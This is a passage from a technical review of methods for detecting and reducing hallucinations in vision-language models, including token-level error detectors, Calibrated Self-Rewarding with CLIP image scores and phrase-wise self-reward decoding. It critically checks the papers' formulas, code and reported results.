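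The benefit that checkers get from splitting a claim into parts may depend largely on whether it leads them to better evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence. The gain almost disappeared when every part came with the same evidence as the original claim. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

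Results for claims about numbers have changed as judges have improved. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting such claims improved a score averaged over the possible verdicts by 31.6%, but it also gave examples of errors from splitting too much and too little. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting reduced the accuracy of language models that reason before giving a verdict. Some of the sub-questions produced by splitting were about side issues and led the reasoning away from the main point. Sampling several lines of reasoning for the same claim already covered its different aspects, which left little for splitting to add.

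### Reading the whole response and marking the errors

The tests above mostly change how much text the judge sees together with how finely it reports errors. A judge can also read the complete response and then list every wrong passage, so that it keeps the context and still scores each part.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in this way on mathematical solutions. Each model received a problem with a complete solution and had to copy out the passages that contained errors. The researchers scored these passages with token-level F1, which combines the share of marked tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the model marked. A model has to do well on both to get a high score.

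On incorrect solutions to a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1 scored 46.6%, QwQ-32B 55.1% and o4-mini 71.4%. All three marked almost none of the text in correct solutions. Min and colleagues also trained their own detector, TokenHD, which gives each token an error score without writing reasoning first. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 64.6%, second to o4-mini.

The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, which also read whole solutions. These two models may agree with o4-mini more than people would, since all three come from OpenAI. Human raters, with help from another language model, gave the labels for mathematics and science an average of 4.63 out of 5. The experiment shows that a capable model can locate errors when it reads the whole solution, but not whether o4-mini would have found more of them by judging one step at a time.

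In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the same approach to responses about images. Their detector receives the image, the question and the complete response, and returns the response with tags around the hallucinated passages. They trained it on nearly 30,000 responses labelled by Gemini 3 Pro, which marked the errors in incorrect responses and inserted errors into correct ones. They then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding it for marking the right passages, finding the right number of them and naming the type of error.

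The test data is MHALO, a benchmark of 2,000 responses from four datasets. Jin and colleagues use two scores. The looser one gives partial credit for any overlap with a true error. The stricter one counts a marked passage only if it shares at least half of the tokens that appear in either the passage or the true error. Suppose the true error is "a blue umbrella" and the judge marks the whole sentence, "He is holding a blue umbrella." The looser score is 60%. The stricter score is zero because only three of the seven tokens match, counting the period.

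| Judge | All four datasets, looser | All four datasets, stricter | M-HalDetect, looser | M-HalDetect, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope-8B | 64.0% | 57.6% | 47.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.3% | 48.6% | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.6% | 47.8% | 48.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5 | 52.1% | 40.2% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the model before training | 36.9% | 30.4% | 18.6% | 13.7% |

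A trained model with 8 billion parameters can thus locate errors more accurately than much larger general models. Its advantage is mostly in geometry and mathematics, and in marking exactly where errors begin and end. On M-HalDetect, the dataset of image descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the looser score. HalluScope probably also benefited from training on other examples from all four datasets, although the team removed duplicates.

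Every judge in the table scored below 50% on the image descriptions, partly because of errors in where the marked passages began and ended. In one example that Jin and colleagues discuss, Gemini 3 Pro tended to mark too many neighbouring words. In another, it missed a wrong number completely. Both scores measure location, so a judge that correctly suspected an error somewhere in the response but marked the wrong passage would get no credit. The results therefore don't show how well the same models would do if they only had to say whether a response contained a hallucination.

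### Are process reward models worse at finding errors?

Min and colleagues also compared TokenHD with two process reward models for mathematics. These models score steps, so the team gave each token its step's error score. On the competition problems, the larger model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 34.6% against TokenHD's 64.6%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 8.1% against TokenHD's 65.5%.

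Min and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a process model can give a step with a critical error only a moderate score because the steps around it look plausible. Suppose five tokens in a 30-token step contain a serious mistake, and the model puts the probability of an error at 0.4. All 30 tokens get 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the test records no error. Second, a process model cannot distinguish the five wrong tokens from the 25 correct ones.

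The second limitation makes the comparison rather unfair. Under the rubric, the reference labels should cover only the shortest passage that contains the error. If the process model scored the step in this example as certainly wrong, it would mark all 30 tokens. These would include every wrong token, but only one in six of them would be wrong, giving an F1 of 29%. A model that judges steps fairly well could therefore score 34.6% on this test.

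The fixed threshold may also put the process models at a disadvantage. TokenHD was trained on token labels, with extra weight on the rare hallucinated tokens, whereas the process models were trained to score steps. A lower threshold might have caught the error that scored 0.4. Min and colleagues report threshold-independent results for TokenHD and the general language models, but not for the process models.

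The results outside mathematics are harder to dismiss. The larger process model scored between 8% and 14% on science and finance questions, well below the 29% in the example. TokenHD, also trained only on mathematics, did much better on these questions. The process model may have scored low partly because it gave bad steps moderate scores, but Min and colleagues don't test that explanation separately. A fairer comparison would measure how well both kinds of detector identify the steps that contain an error.

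Their experiment on correcting mistakes suggests that locating errors exactly may not matter much for some purposes. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to fix each of its incorrect solutions. It succeeded in 16.9% of cases when told only that the solution was wrong. Marking the suspect tokens raised this to 19.9%, and marking whole paragraphs raised it to 19.1%. Marking the true error locations raised it only to 20.3%. The paragraph marks came from TokenHD's own scores, so this compares coarse and fine marking by the same detector. Token marks had a clearer advantage on the first attempt, with 11.4% success against 8.9% for paragraph marks.

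Jin and colleagues found something similar with images. After four rounds of feedback, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.8% of questions correctly when told only that its answer might be wrong, and 77.6% when the feedback also marked the errors. Explaining what was wrong and how to fix it raised the figure to 81.2%.

### What isolated parts cannot show

Some problems are visible only when the parts are read together. In the third sentence of the park description, "He is holding a blue umbrella", "He" refers to the man on the bench. If the photograph also showed a second man, with a blue umbrella, a judge that saw only this sentence could reasonably accept it. Replacing "He" with "The man on the bench" would prevent this.

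In practice, the benefit of rewriting is uncertain. *MiniCheck* reports a test in which GPT-4 added missing context to sentences from seven datasets, changing between 11% and 57% of them. None of the eight checkers improved on average, and six got slightly worse, probably because the documents made it clear enough who or what each sentence was about. The paper still recommends rewriting when the checker has to search for evidence, because a search for "he" is unlikely to find the right document.

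Judging each part separately can also miss contradictions. Suppose a description says that the man has just sat down, and later that he has been on the bench for hours. The photograph doesn't show whether either claim is true. A judge that penalises only known falsehoods might accept both. A judge that requires support from the image would reject both, but requiring support doesn't always catch contradictions when there are several sources. In *MiniCheck*'s procedure, a sentence passes if any one document supports it, so two contradictory sentences can both pass if the documents disagree.

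Splitting can also remove the connection between two true claims. "The man is resting because his bicycle has a flat tyre" might become "The man is resting" and "His bicycle has a flat tyre". Both could be true even if he stopped to read the newspaper. A judge that sees the original sentence can check whether the flat tyre is the reason he is resting. Hu and colleagues list missing causes, comparisons and contrasts among splitting errors.

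Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing statement has no score. An answer about a medicine could describe its benefits accurately but leave out a dangerous side effect, and every claim in it would pass. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods such as FActScore assess only what the response includes. Reading the whole answer isn't enough to catch an omission, because the judge also has to know what should have been there.

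Wang and colleagues therefore give the judge a checklist for each question. Two language models independently draft the points that a good answer should cover, and a third merges their lists into required and optional points. An answer that covers all the required points scores 0.8, and only then can optional points add at most 0.2. An answer with three of four required points gets 0.6, however many optional points it includes. This method also scores parts, but the parts come from the question rather than the response. It can't replace fact-checking, because an answer can cover every required point and still contain false claims.

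## Calibrated Self-Rewarding: a sentence reward that includes the image

In self-rewarding training, a vision-language model writes several responses to a prompt, judges which are better and trains on those preferences. This avoids the cost of human labels or a stronger model. But a model that mentions an umbrella because umbrellas are plausible in a park may rate the sentence highly for the same reason. *Vision-SR1*, a later self-rewarding method, addresses a similar tendency of vision-language models to skip the image and rely on what they learned from text.

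Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), by Zhou and colleagues, rewards each sentence using the model's own score and a visual constraint, a second score for how well the sentence matches the image. CSR greatly reduced hallucinated objects in the team's tests, but the experiments are much better evidence for the visual constraint than for scoring sentences separately.

### From candidate sentences to a preference pair

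CSR generates responses with a sentence-level form of beam search, a procedure that extends several unfinished texts in parallel. The model writes several candidates for the first sentence. CSR keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, the model writes several next sentences for each, and the process repeats until the responses are complete. Ordinary beam search discards the worst candidates, but CSR keeps some because DPO also needs a rejected response. A diversity penalty discourages repetition among the candidates.

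Each sentence s gets two scores. The score R<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, which is the product of its token probabilities given the prompt x and the text so far:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

This score doesn't measure whether the sentence follows the instructions or is true, although Zhou and colleagues call it an instruction-following score. It also favours short sentences. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 5-token sentence scores 0.33 and a 20-token sentence scores 0.01.

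The image score R<sub>I</sub> comes from CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. CLIP's training on captioned pictures gives an image and a matching text vectors that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar those directions are. To calculate it, multiply the vectors number by number, add the products, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of numbers, and even a good caption usually has a cosine closer to 0.3. CSR multiplies the cosine by 100 and replaces negative values with zero:

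$$R_I(s) = \max\big(100 \cdot \cos(\mathcal{F}_I(x_v), \mathcal{F}_T(s)),\ 0\big)$$

Here 𝓕<sub>I</sub>(x<sub>v</sub>) is the vector for the image and 𝓕<sub>T</sub>(s) is the vector for the sentence. This kind of score is commonly used to evaluate captions. It doesn't require reference captions (Lightning AI's *CLIPScore* guide), so CSR can apply it to any image. But it measures overall similarity, so it can miss a small error.

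Calibrated Self-Rewarding uses a CLIP model whose image encoder matches the one in the vision-language model it trains. This keeps the method close to self-rewarding, since CLIP's text encoder is the main outside component. But if the image encoder misses a detail, neither the model nor the image score can use it.

CLIP's text encoder also accepts only short texts, so CSR limits each new sentence to 74 tokens. Many complete descriptions would be too long for the encoder, which is a practical reason to score sentences separately, unrelated to credit assignment.

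The two scores are then mixed, with λ setting the weight of the image:

$$R(s) = \lambda\, R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\, R_T(s)$$

In the main experiments, λ is 0.9. A response's score is the sum of its sentence scores, which tends to favour responses with more sentences. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one.

CSR uses the sentence scores only to choose its training data, not to assign credit within a response during training. It trains with ordinary DPO, which compares the two complete responses and so penalizes true sentences in the rejected response along with false ones. The exception is any opening sentences that both responses share, because these add the same amount to both log-ratios and cancel in the DPO loss.

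To start the next round, the improved model generates new pairs for the same roughly 13,000 images and prompts. Each round uses the model from the previous round as the DPO reference. DPO therefore penalizes only changes made in the current round, and the model can move further from the original each time. The main experiments used three rounds. Fine-tuning on a single GPU took about 3.5 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model.

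Zhou and colleagues also give a reason for using the model's own bad responses. They had GPT-4 turn the preferred responses in 500 samples into bad ones by adding or changing details. The model's probabilities separated these altered responses from good ones more clearly than they separated its own rejected responses from good ones. The researchers argue that the model learns less from pairs that are so easy to separate. This is plausible, but they describe the result as only partial support, and the test didn't compare models trained on the two kinds of pair.

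### A worked example and a problem of scale

Suppose the model has described the man on the bench and the dog, and now has two candidates for the third sentence. The photograph shows the man reading a newspaper. The probabilities and cosines below are invented.

| | "He is holding a blue umbrella." | "He is reading a newspaper." |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 |
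| R<sub>T</sub> | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Cosine with the image | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| R<sub>I</sub> | 22 | 26 |
| R with λ = 0.9 | 19.80 | 23.40 |
| R with λ = 0.1 | 2.23 | 2.62 |

The model assigns the umbrella sentence about twice the probability, but the image score reverses the order. This happens even when λ is 0.1, because R<sub>I</sub> can be as high as 100 and R<sub>T</sub> can't exceed 1. With the formulas as printed, the likelihood score would almost never affect the choice.

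The reported results don't fit these formulas. The average rewards for preferred and rejected responses are all between 0.45 and 0.51, whereas a single sentence in the example scores about 20. Changing λ also had a large effect on hallucination, and training with the image score alone worked much less well than training with both scores. Neither should happen if the image score determines nearly every choice. The two scores were therefore probably on a similar scale in the experiments.

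The published code only partly explains the difference. The repository for the 13-billion-parameter model after one round, charlesdj's *CSR_LLaVA_1.5_13b_1Iteration*, includes a script that generates candidates but none that calculates CLIP scores. The sampling script adds the score that beam search returns for each sentence to a running total, whereas the printed formula multiplies probabilities. MindNLP's *beam search*, a version of the same routine for another framework, calculates that score by adding up the log probabilities of the tokens and dividing by the length raised to a power. When the power is 1, the score is a per-token average, so long sentences no longer score lower just for being long.

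Suppose that R<sub>T</sub> is this average turned back into a probability and R<sub>I</sub> is the cosine without the factor of 100. The umbrella sentence would then have an R<sub>T</sub> of 0.62 and the newspaper sentence 0.51. With λ at 0.9, the newspaper sentence scores higher, 0.285 to 0.260. With λ at 0.1, the umbrella sentence scores higher, 0.58 to 0.48. λ matters on this scale, as it did in the experiments, although the actual scaling may have been different.

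The script also differs from the paper's description of the search, in which the combined score determines which sentences go forward. The script ranks candidates by the language score alone, and by default it keeps the highest-scoring candidate and the two lowest-scoring ones. If the reported experiments used this version, the image could have affected only the later choice between finished responses. The search would then have explored text that was especially likely or unlikely under the model, regardless of the image.

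### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Zhou and colleagues tested CSR on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023 that is now several generations old. They measured CHAIR on 500 MSCOCO images. The self-rewarding baseline in the table uses the same images and prompts as CSR, but the model chooses the better of two complete responses.

| Model | Training | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE accuracy | Average length |
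|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 48.8% | 14.9% | 85.90% | 89.0 |
| 7B | Self-rewarding | 24.0% | 6.7% | 86.88% | not reported |
| 7B | CSR, three rounds | 21.0% | 6.0% | 87.01% | 83.3 |
| 13B | None | 48.3% | 14.1% | 85.90% | 89.7 |
| 13B | Self-rewarding | 37.0% | 8.8% | 86.58% | not reported |
| 13B | CSR, three rounds | 28.0% | 7.3% | 87.30% | 107.8 |

CSR's benefit showed up mostly in the descriptions the models wrote. It more than halved the share of the smaller model's descriptions with a hallucinated object and cut the larger model's share by about 42%, drops far too large to be chance. Accuracy on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects, rose by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. That is weak evidence of improvement, given the errors in POPE's labels.

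The larger model's CHAIR-S fell even though its descriptions became 20% longer, so shorter responses can't explain its result. The smaller model's descriptions became 6% shorter, which seems too small a change to account for its 57% drop in CHAIR-S.

The model could still have mentioned fewer objects without writing less. Naming fewer objects leaves fewer chances for an error, and CHAIR doesn't penalize omissions. In one example in the paper, the original model describes a bus, a building, several cars, three people and a traffic light. The CSR model mentions the bus, the word "Artesia" on its sign and one car, and refers only generally to pedestrians and other vehicles. One example can't show how common this was, but a count of the objects mentioned before and after training would help, particularly alongside the share of the objects in each image that the description includes.

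Most of the improvement came early. The smaller model's CHAIR-S score fell to 26.6% after one round, 21.0% after three and 18.3% after five. The larger model's score fell to 36.0% in the first round, didn't improve in the second, reached 28.0% in the third and then levelled off.

A higher weight on the image reduced hallucination further. For the smaller model after three rounds, a λ of 0.1 gave a CHAIR-S of 40.8%, 0.5 gave 28.2% and 0.9 gave 21.0%. CHAIR-I fell from 10.2% to 6.7% and then 6.0%. The comparison didn't include weights between 0.9 and 1, but training with the image score alone did worse on average over all the benchmarks. The best weight may therefore be near 0.9 but below 1.

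CSR also compared well with training on preference data from other projects. RLHF-V, which uses human corrections of hallucinated passages, gave the smaller model a CHAIR-S of 29.7%. POVID, which uses responses that GPT-4 deliberately made worse and errors the model makes when the image is noisy, gave 35.2%. Most of these figures came from an earlier paper, and at least two of the other baselines had only one round of DPO, so CSR's 26.6% after one round is the fairer comparison. Its lead over RLHF-V is then about 3 points, which could easily be chance with 500 images.

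With CSR, hallucination fell much less in Vila 7B, another vision-language model, which hallucinated less to begin with. Its CHAIR-S fell from 31.0% to 28.0% after three rounds, but chance could again explain the difference. CHAIR-I fell from 8.8% to 7.9% after one round and then rose to 8.2%. Other abilities improved more. Accuracy on VisWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, rose from 57.8% to 62.7%. CSR seems to have helped Vila answer questions about images, but the evidence that it reduced Vila's hallucinations is weak.

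### The reward gap and the attention maps

The team also looked at how the training pairs changed over the rounds. The next table shows the pairs' average rewards for the 7B model, the gap calculated from those averages, and the model's CHAIR-S after training on the pairs.

| Round | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | CHAIR-S after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4885 | 0.4551 | 0.0334 | 26.6% |
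| 2 | 0.5040 | 0.4788 | 0.0252 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 0.5052 | 0.4789 | 0.0263 | 21.0% |
| 4 | 0.5055 | 0.4794 | 0.0261 | 19.0% |
| 5 | 0.5066 | 0.4799 | 0.0267 | 18.3% |

The paper lists these rewards beside average benchmark scores, but each score is one round behind, so the score for round 1 is that of the untrained model. This makes sense if each row describes the model that generated the pairs, before it trained on them.

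On their project page, Zhou and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that CSR raises the quality of the model's worst responses. The rewards after the first round fit this, because the rejected responses gained 0.0237 and the preferred ones 0.0155. In the paper, they add that pairs which are harder to tell apart strengthen learning. But the gap shrank only once, then stayed almost the same for three rounds while CHAIR-S continued to fall, so a shrinking gap can't explain the later progress.

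The gap between the best and worst candidates' scores could also shrink because training makes the model's responses less varied, even if neither candidate has become more accurate. A smaller gap makes it easier for an error in the CLIP score to put the wrong response first. The rise in rewards isn't independent evidence of quality, because the training aims to raise them.

The attention maps are meant to show why CSR works. Attention scores describe how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, including those that represent the image, when it computes the next one. Zhou and colleagues compared maps for the original model, the self-rewarding model and the CSR model, and found that CSR increased attention to some image tokens and reduced reliance on the preceding text, as one would expect if the image term worked as intended. But the maps in the paper illustrate a single picture of a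 bus, and the three models describe it in different words, which could change the attention scores. Stronger attention to an image token also doesn't prove that the model used it correctly.

### Did scoring sentences help?

Zhou and colleagues argue that rewarding each sentence gives more detailed guidance than a single reward and is more robust. Their experiments don't test this directly. In their ablation, they remove one of the two scores to see what each contributes, but they always reward sentence by sentence. They report the results as an average over all the benchmarks.

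| Reward for each sentence | 7B average | 13B average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.96 | 67.56 |
| Only R<sub>T</sub> | 67.66 | 68.70 |
| Only R<sub>I</sub> | 66.77 | 68.23 |
| Both | 70.99 | 71.10 |

The two scores together improved the smaller model by 5.03 points, which is the 7.62% improvement in the paper's abstract. Separately they added 1.70 and 0.81 points, so they appear to complement each other. This is probably because CLIP doesn't measure whether a sentence is fluent or answers the question, and the likelihood score doesn't measure whether a plausible object is actually in the picture. These results are good evidence for combining the scores, but they don't show how the size of the scored unit matters, because all three trained versions score sentences.

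The closest comparison with a whole-response reward is the self-rewarding baseline. The ablation doesn't include it, but the paper gives its result on every benchmark, so the average can be worked out. The paper lists averages for the successive rounds of CSR, and one method of calculation reproduces them exactly. It divides the perception score on MME, a broad test of vision-language models, by 16 and the cognition score by 4. It subtracts each CHAIR score from 100 so that higher is better, leaves the other eight results as they are, and takes the mean of all twelve. For the 7B self-rewarding model this gives

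$$\frac{94.10+90.63+86.88+69.6+64.5+61.7+61.2+60.0+53.9+31.4+76.0+93.3}{12} = \frac{843.21}{12} = 70.27$$

The terms are MME perception, MME cognition, POPE, ScienceQA, MMBench, GQA, LLaVA-W, SEED, VisWiz, MM-Vet, CHAIR-S and CHAIR-I. The 13B self-rewarding model scores 69.43 by the same calculation.

The whole-response baseline scores 70.27, and sentence scoring without the image scores 67.66 in the ablation. The ablation must have used a slightly different average, because the untrained 7B model scores 65.96 there and 66.61 by the calculation above. It is therefore safer to compare each method's gain over the untrained model, with both scores taken from the same average.

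| Method | Unit | Image term | 7B gain | 13B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Whole response | No | 3.66 | 1.35 |
| Only R<sub>T</sub> | Sentence | No | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| CSR, in the ablation | Sentence | Yes | 5.03 | 3.54 |
| CSR, recalculated | Sentence | Yes | 5.48 | 3.87 |

The method of averaging changes the gains in the two CSR rows by less than half a point. This is too little to reverse the result for the 7B model, where judging whole responses gained about twice as much as scoring sentences by likelihood. The difference for the 13B model is too small to interpret.

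The CHAIR-S results are similar. With λ at 0.1, CSR scored sentences and gave some weight to the image, but 40.8% of the 7B model's descriptions still contained a hallucinated object. The self-rewarding version, which has no image term, reached 24.0%. Full CSR reached 21.0%, but the 3-point difference is 15 of the 500 descriptions. If the two sets of descriptions were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so chance could explain it. The 9-point difference between CSR and self-rewarding for the 13B model is more convincing, at about three standard errors.

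The self-rewarding result doesn't prove that whole-response rewards are better, because the baseline judges responses differently. It has LLaVA pick the better of two responses, while R<sub>T</sub> measures how likely the model was to write a sentence. A model might detect an error when comparing two texts even if it was likely to write that error itself. LLaVA can also use the image in its comparison, although nothing in the reward requires it to. The candidates differ too, since self-rewarding samples two responses and CSR selects extremes from a larger search.

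CHAIR may also make the self-rewarding model look better than it is. The model's description of the bus includes general remarks about the role of public transport in city life, which contain no objects for the metric to check. On LLaVA-W, a test with 60 questions about 24 images, the 7B self-rewarding model scored 61.2, below the untrained model's 63.4, while CSR scored 71.1. This small test accounts for 45% of the difference between the two methods' 7B averages.

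A direct test of sentence-level scoring would keep the image term but score only complete responses. For example, the model could sample complete responses, and a version of CLIP that accepts longer text could give each a single score, with the same likelihood term and number of candidates as CSR. If CSR still did better, sentence-level scoring would explain some of the difference. Since DPO compares complete responses in both cases, the advantage could come only from a better search or a more accurate ranking.

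Some evidence suggests that the search itself could be improved. *Scaling Inference Time Search with Vision Value Model* (Wang, 2025) introduces a model that scores each step by its expected long-term value. In evaluations by GPT and by people, captions from a search guided by this model consistently beat those from a search guided by CLIP scores. One plausible reason is that CLIP scores only the current sentence, not the errors that sentence may lead to.

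### What the theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues also argue for CSR theoretically, proving that adding some weight on the image improves the result when a model relies too much on text. Their theorem uses a single score for each response, so it can support the image term but not the division into sentences.

The proof replaces images and texts with vectors of continuous numbers. The ideal response is a linear combination of the image x<sub>v</sub> and the text prompt x<sub>t</sub>, plus noise. The model's typical response combines the same two inputs using its own weights, V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub>. The likelihood score falls as a response's squared distance from that typical response grows. The image score rises as the response aligns more closely with the image.

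λ has opposite meanings in the method and the proof. In the method, λ is the weight of the image score, and the experiments set it to 0.9. In the proof, λ is the weight of the likelihood score, so λ = 1 means that the image score isn't used. The section on the theorem repeats the method's formula but contradicts it by describing λ = 1 as the case without the image.

With the proof's definition, maximising the reward gives this preferred response:

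$$y_w = V_1x_v + V_2x_t + \frac{1-\lambda}{2\lambda}\,U_1U_1^{\top}x_v$$

The first two terms are the response the model would typically give, and the third adds the part of the image that CLIP captures, which the matrix U<sub>1</sub> picks out. The third term grows as the weight on the likelihood score shrinks. (The printed proof omits the 2, which doesn't affect the argument.) The theorem assumes that training moves the model exactly to this preferred response.

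An example with single numbers shows why this helps. Let v stand for the image and t for the text, and suppose they are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The ideal response is v + 0.2t, but the model ignores the image and responds with t. The theorem measures how well the response, multiplied by the best constant, predicts the ideal. The best constant for t is 0.2, which recovers the text part but misses the image part entirely, so the mean squared error is 1. If the reward adds v to the response, making it v + t, the best constant is 0.6 and the error falls to 0.32.

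The theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions. It assumes that the right answer depends mainly on the image and that the model depends mainly on the text, and the proof simplifies this to a model that ignores the image completely. Under those conditions, adding image information should help. The theorem also shows only that some weight on the image is better than none. It doesn't identify the best weight or imply that more is always better.

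It also assumes unlimited training data for CLIP, so that its encoders recover the underlying image and text signals without noise. For the park photograph, the image score would then reliably reflect what the man is holding. A real CLIP score might still be high for "He is holding a blue umbrella", because the picture matches most of what the sentence suggests, a man outdoors with something in his hands.

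## Other ways to tie a reward to the image, and what CLIP scores miss

A CLIP score measures how closely a sentence matches an image overall, so it is a weak test of whether the sentence is true. Researchers have tried replacing it with a detector trained on hallucinated phrases, a check on whether a description contains enough to answer a question, or a comparison of the model's word choices with and without extra information about the image. All three have improved results in at least some tests, but each can also highly reward text that is wrong or incomplete.

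### What a CLIP score can detect

CLIP learned to match each picture with its own caption among many others. The objects are often enough to find the right one, because few captions in a batch will mention a man, a bench and a dog. This training teaches CLIP a lot about objects and much less about the rest of a sentence's meaning. Some invented errors about the park photograph show the problem:

| Sentence | Type of error | Why its CLIP score may still be high |
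|---|---|---|
| "He is holding a blue umbrella." | Object | The man and the outdoor setting match, although a wrong object is the error CLIP is most likely to detect |
| "Two brown dogs lie at his feet." | Count | The picture does contain a brown dog |
| "A black dog lies at his feet." | Attribute | The dog matches, and something else in the picture may be black |
| "A man lies at the feet of a dog." | Relation | The man and the dog are both there |
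| "There is no bicycle." | Negation | The word "bicycle" matches the bicycle |

Negation can also lower the score of a true sentence. For example, "There is no umbrella" mentions an object that isn't in the picture.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, tested raw CLIP similarity as a guide for LLaVA-1.5-7B while it wrote image descriptions. They used the CLIP model that supplies LLaVA-1.5's image encoder. The next table compares raw CLIP similarity with no guide and with a version of CLIP that they trained to detect hallucinations. All results are on AMBER, a benchmark that measures both hallucination and how many of an image's labelled objects the description mentions.

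| Guide | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Responses with a hallucination | Labelled objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Raw CLIP | 8.7% | 24.4% | 41.7% |
| Trained CLIP | 3.9% | 20.1% | 48.2% |

With raw CLIP, fewer responses contained a hallucination, but a larger share of the objects mentioned were wrong. The model seems to have mentioned fewer objects, dropping correct ones at least as fast as wrong ones. Counting only how many responses had errors would have shown a large improvement.

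The comparison may be unfair to raw CLIP. The method intervenes whenever a phrase scores 30 or less, and even good captions often score about 30 with an ordinary CLIP model. If the team kept the same threshold, the raw version would have intervened on many correct phrases. CSR got much better results with a CLIP score, but it didn't rely on that score alone.

### Do newer versions of CLIP help?

A newer encoder trained to match finer details doesn't necessarily detect hallucinations better. Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with Open-CLIP, the model they started from, and with FG-CLIP, a 2025 model designed for fine-grained matching. Each classified single sentences as hallucinated or not. On sentences from AMBER, FG-CLIP was right 53.1% of the time, Open-CLIP 75.0% and their detector 80.5%. On M-HalDetect, the figures were 60.6%, 68.9% and 72.0%.

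Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test sentences belongs to the positive class. This share should be the same for all three models if they classified the same sentences, but the published figures for the AMBER sentences imply 45% for FG-CLIP, 78% for Open-CLIP and 87% for the trained detector.

If the numbers are correct, they also imply that all three models have a balanced accuracy of 57% to 58% on AMBER and 61% to 64% on M-HalDetect. Guessing would give 50% on either. Most of the apparent difference between the models would then come from the mix of sentences. Either the table contains errors or none of these detectors is very good, so the table is poor evidence that one version of CLIP beats another.

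### Training CLIP on a model's own judgements

Zhang and colleagues trained their detector on LLaVA's "Yes" or "No" judgements of phrases from its own image descriptions. To get enough errors, they had LLaVA describe both clean and noisy images, sometimes with a prompt that invited it to add plausible details. They split the descriptions into phrases at punctuation marks and conjunctions, then gave LLaVA the clean image and asked whether each phrase had the right objects, quantities, positions and attributes.

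This produced about 400,000 phrases labelled as faithful and 40,000 labelled as hallucinated. One of the three terms in the training loss compares a faithful phrase with a hallucinated one for the same image:

$$\max(0,\; c^- - c^+ + 0.3)\; p^+ p^-$$

Here c<sup>+</sup> and c<sup>−</sup> are the cosines of the faithful and hallucinated phrases with the image, and p<sup>+</sup> and p<sup>−</sup> are LLaVA's confidence in the two labels. Suppose the faithful phrase "reading a newspaper" has a cosine of 0.28 and the hallucinated phrase "holding a blue umbrella" has 0.25. The faithful phrase scores higher, but only by 0.03, so the first factor is 0.27. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.19. The loss reaches zero only when the gap is at least 0.3. The other two terms train the model to classify the phrases and to give hallucinated phrases about the same image similar vectors.

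LLaVA's labels were fairly good, agreeing with AMBER's evaluation tool on 87.4% of 3,407 samples. Their precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 87%, far above the 58% for the detector trained on such labels, although the test samples differed. Much of what LLaVA can judge by answering a direct question may be lost when CLIP expresses it as a similarity between two vectors.

Self-judgement worked better for some models than for others. Another vision-language model, InstructBLIP, was poor at detecting its own hallucinations, and a detector trained on LLaVA-Next's judgements brought no substantial gains. For both models, the team used the detector trained on LLaVA-1.5's judgements instead.

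### Choosing phrases during decoding

Zhang and colleagues use the detector while the vision-language model writes, without changing the model. Their method, Phase-wise Self-Reward Decoding (PSRD), scores phrases because they found that hallucinated words are most common at the start of a phrase.

When LLaVA begins a phrase, PSRD tries the five most probable first tokens and scores the phrase that follows from each. It accepts a phrase that scores above 30. If none does, it tries visual contrastive decoding, which reduces the probability of words that the model would also choose if given a distorted image.

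PSRD uses a small trial to estimate how strong this contrast needs to be. Suppose a strength of 0.5 raises a phrase's score from 24 to 26. That is 4 points per unit of strength, so the 4 points still needed should take one more unit. PSRD adds 10% to that increase, making it 1.1, and tries a strength of 1.6. If no version passes, it keeps the best phrase it found without contrast, so the response can still contain a phrase that the detector rejects.

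Trying different first tokens seems to matter most. With only one first token and a maximum strength of 3, 8.3% of mentioned objects were hallucinated, slightly more than the 7.8% for LLaVA without PSRD. The rate fell to 6.7% with three first tokens and 3.9% with five. Removing the contrast while keeping the choice of tokens lowered the rate further to 3.5%, but the share of labelled objects mentioned fell from 48.2% to 41.7%. The contrast therefore seems to help mainly by preserving correct content.

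Timing also matters. When PSRD intervened at a random point in the first half of a phrase, 33.6% of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 20.1% when it intervened at the start. Partway through a phrase, the words already generated may commit the model to describing something that isn't in the image.

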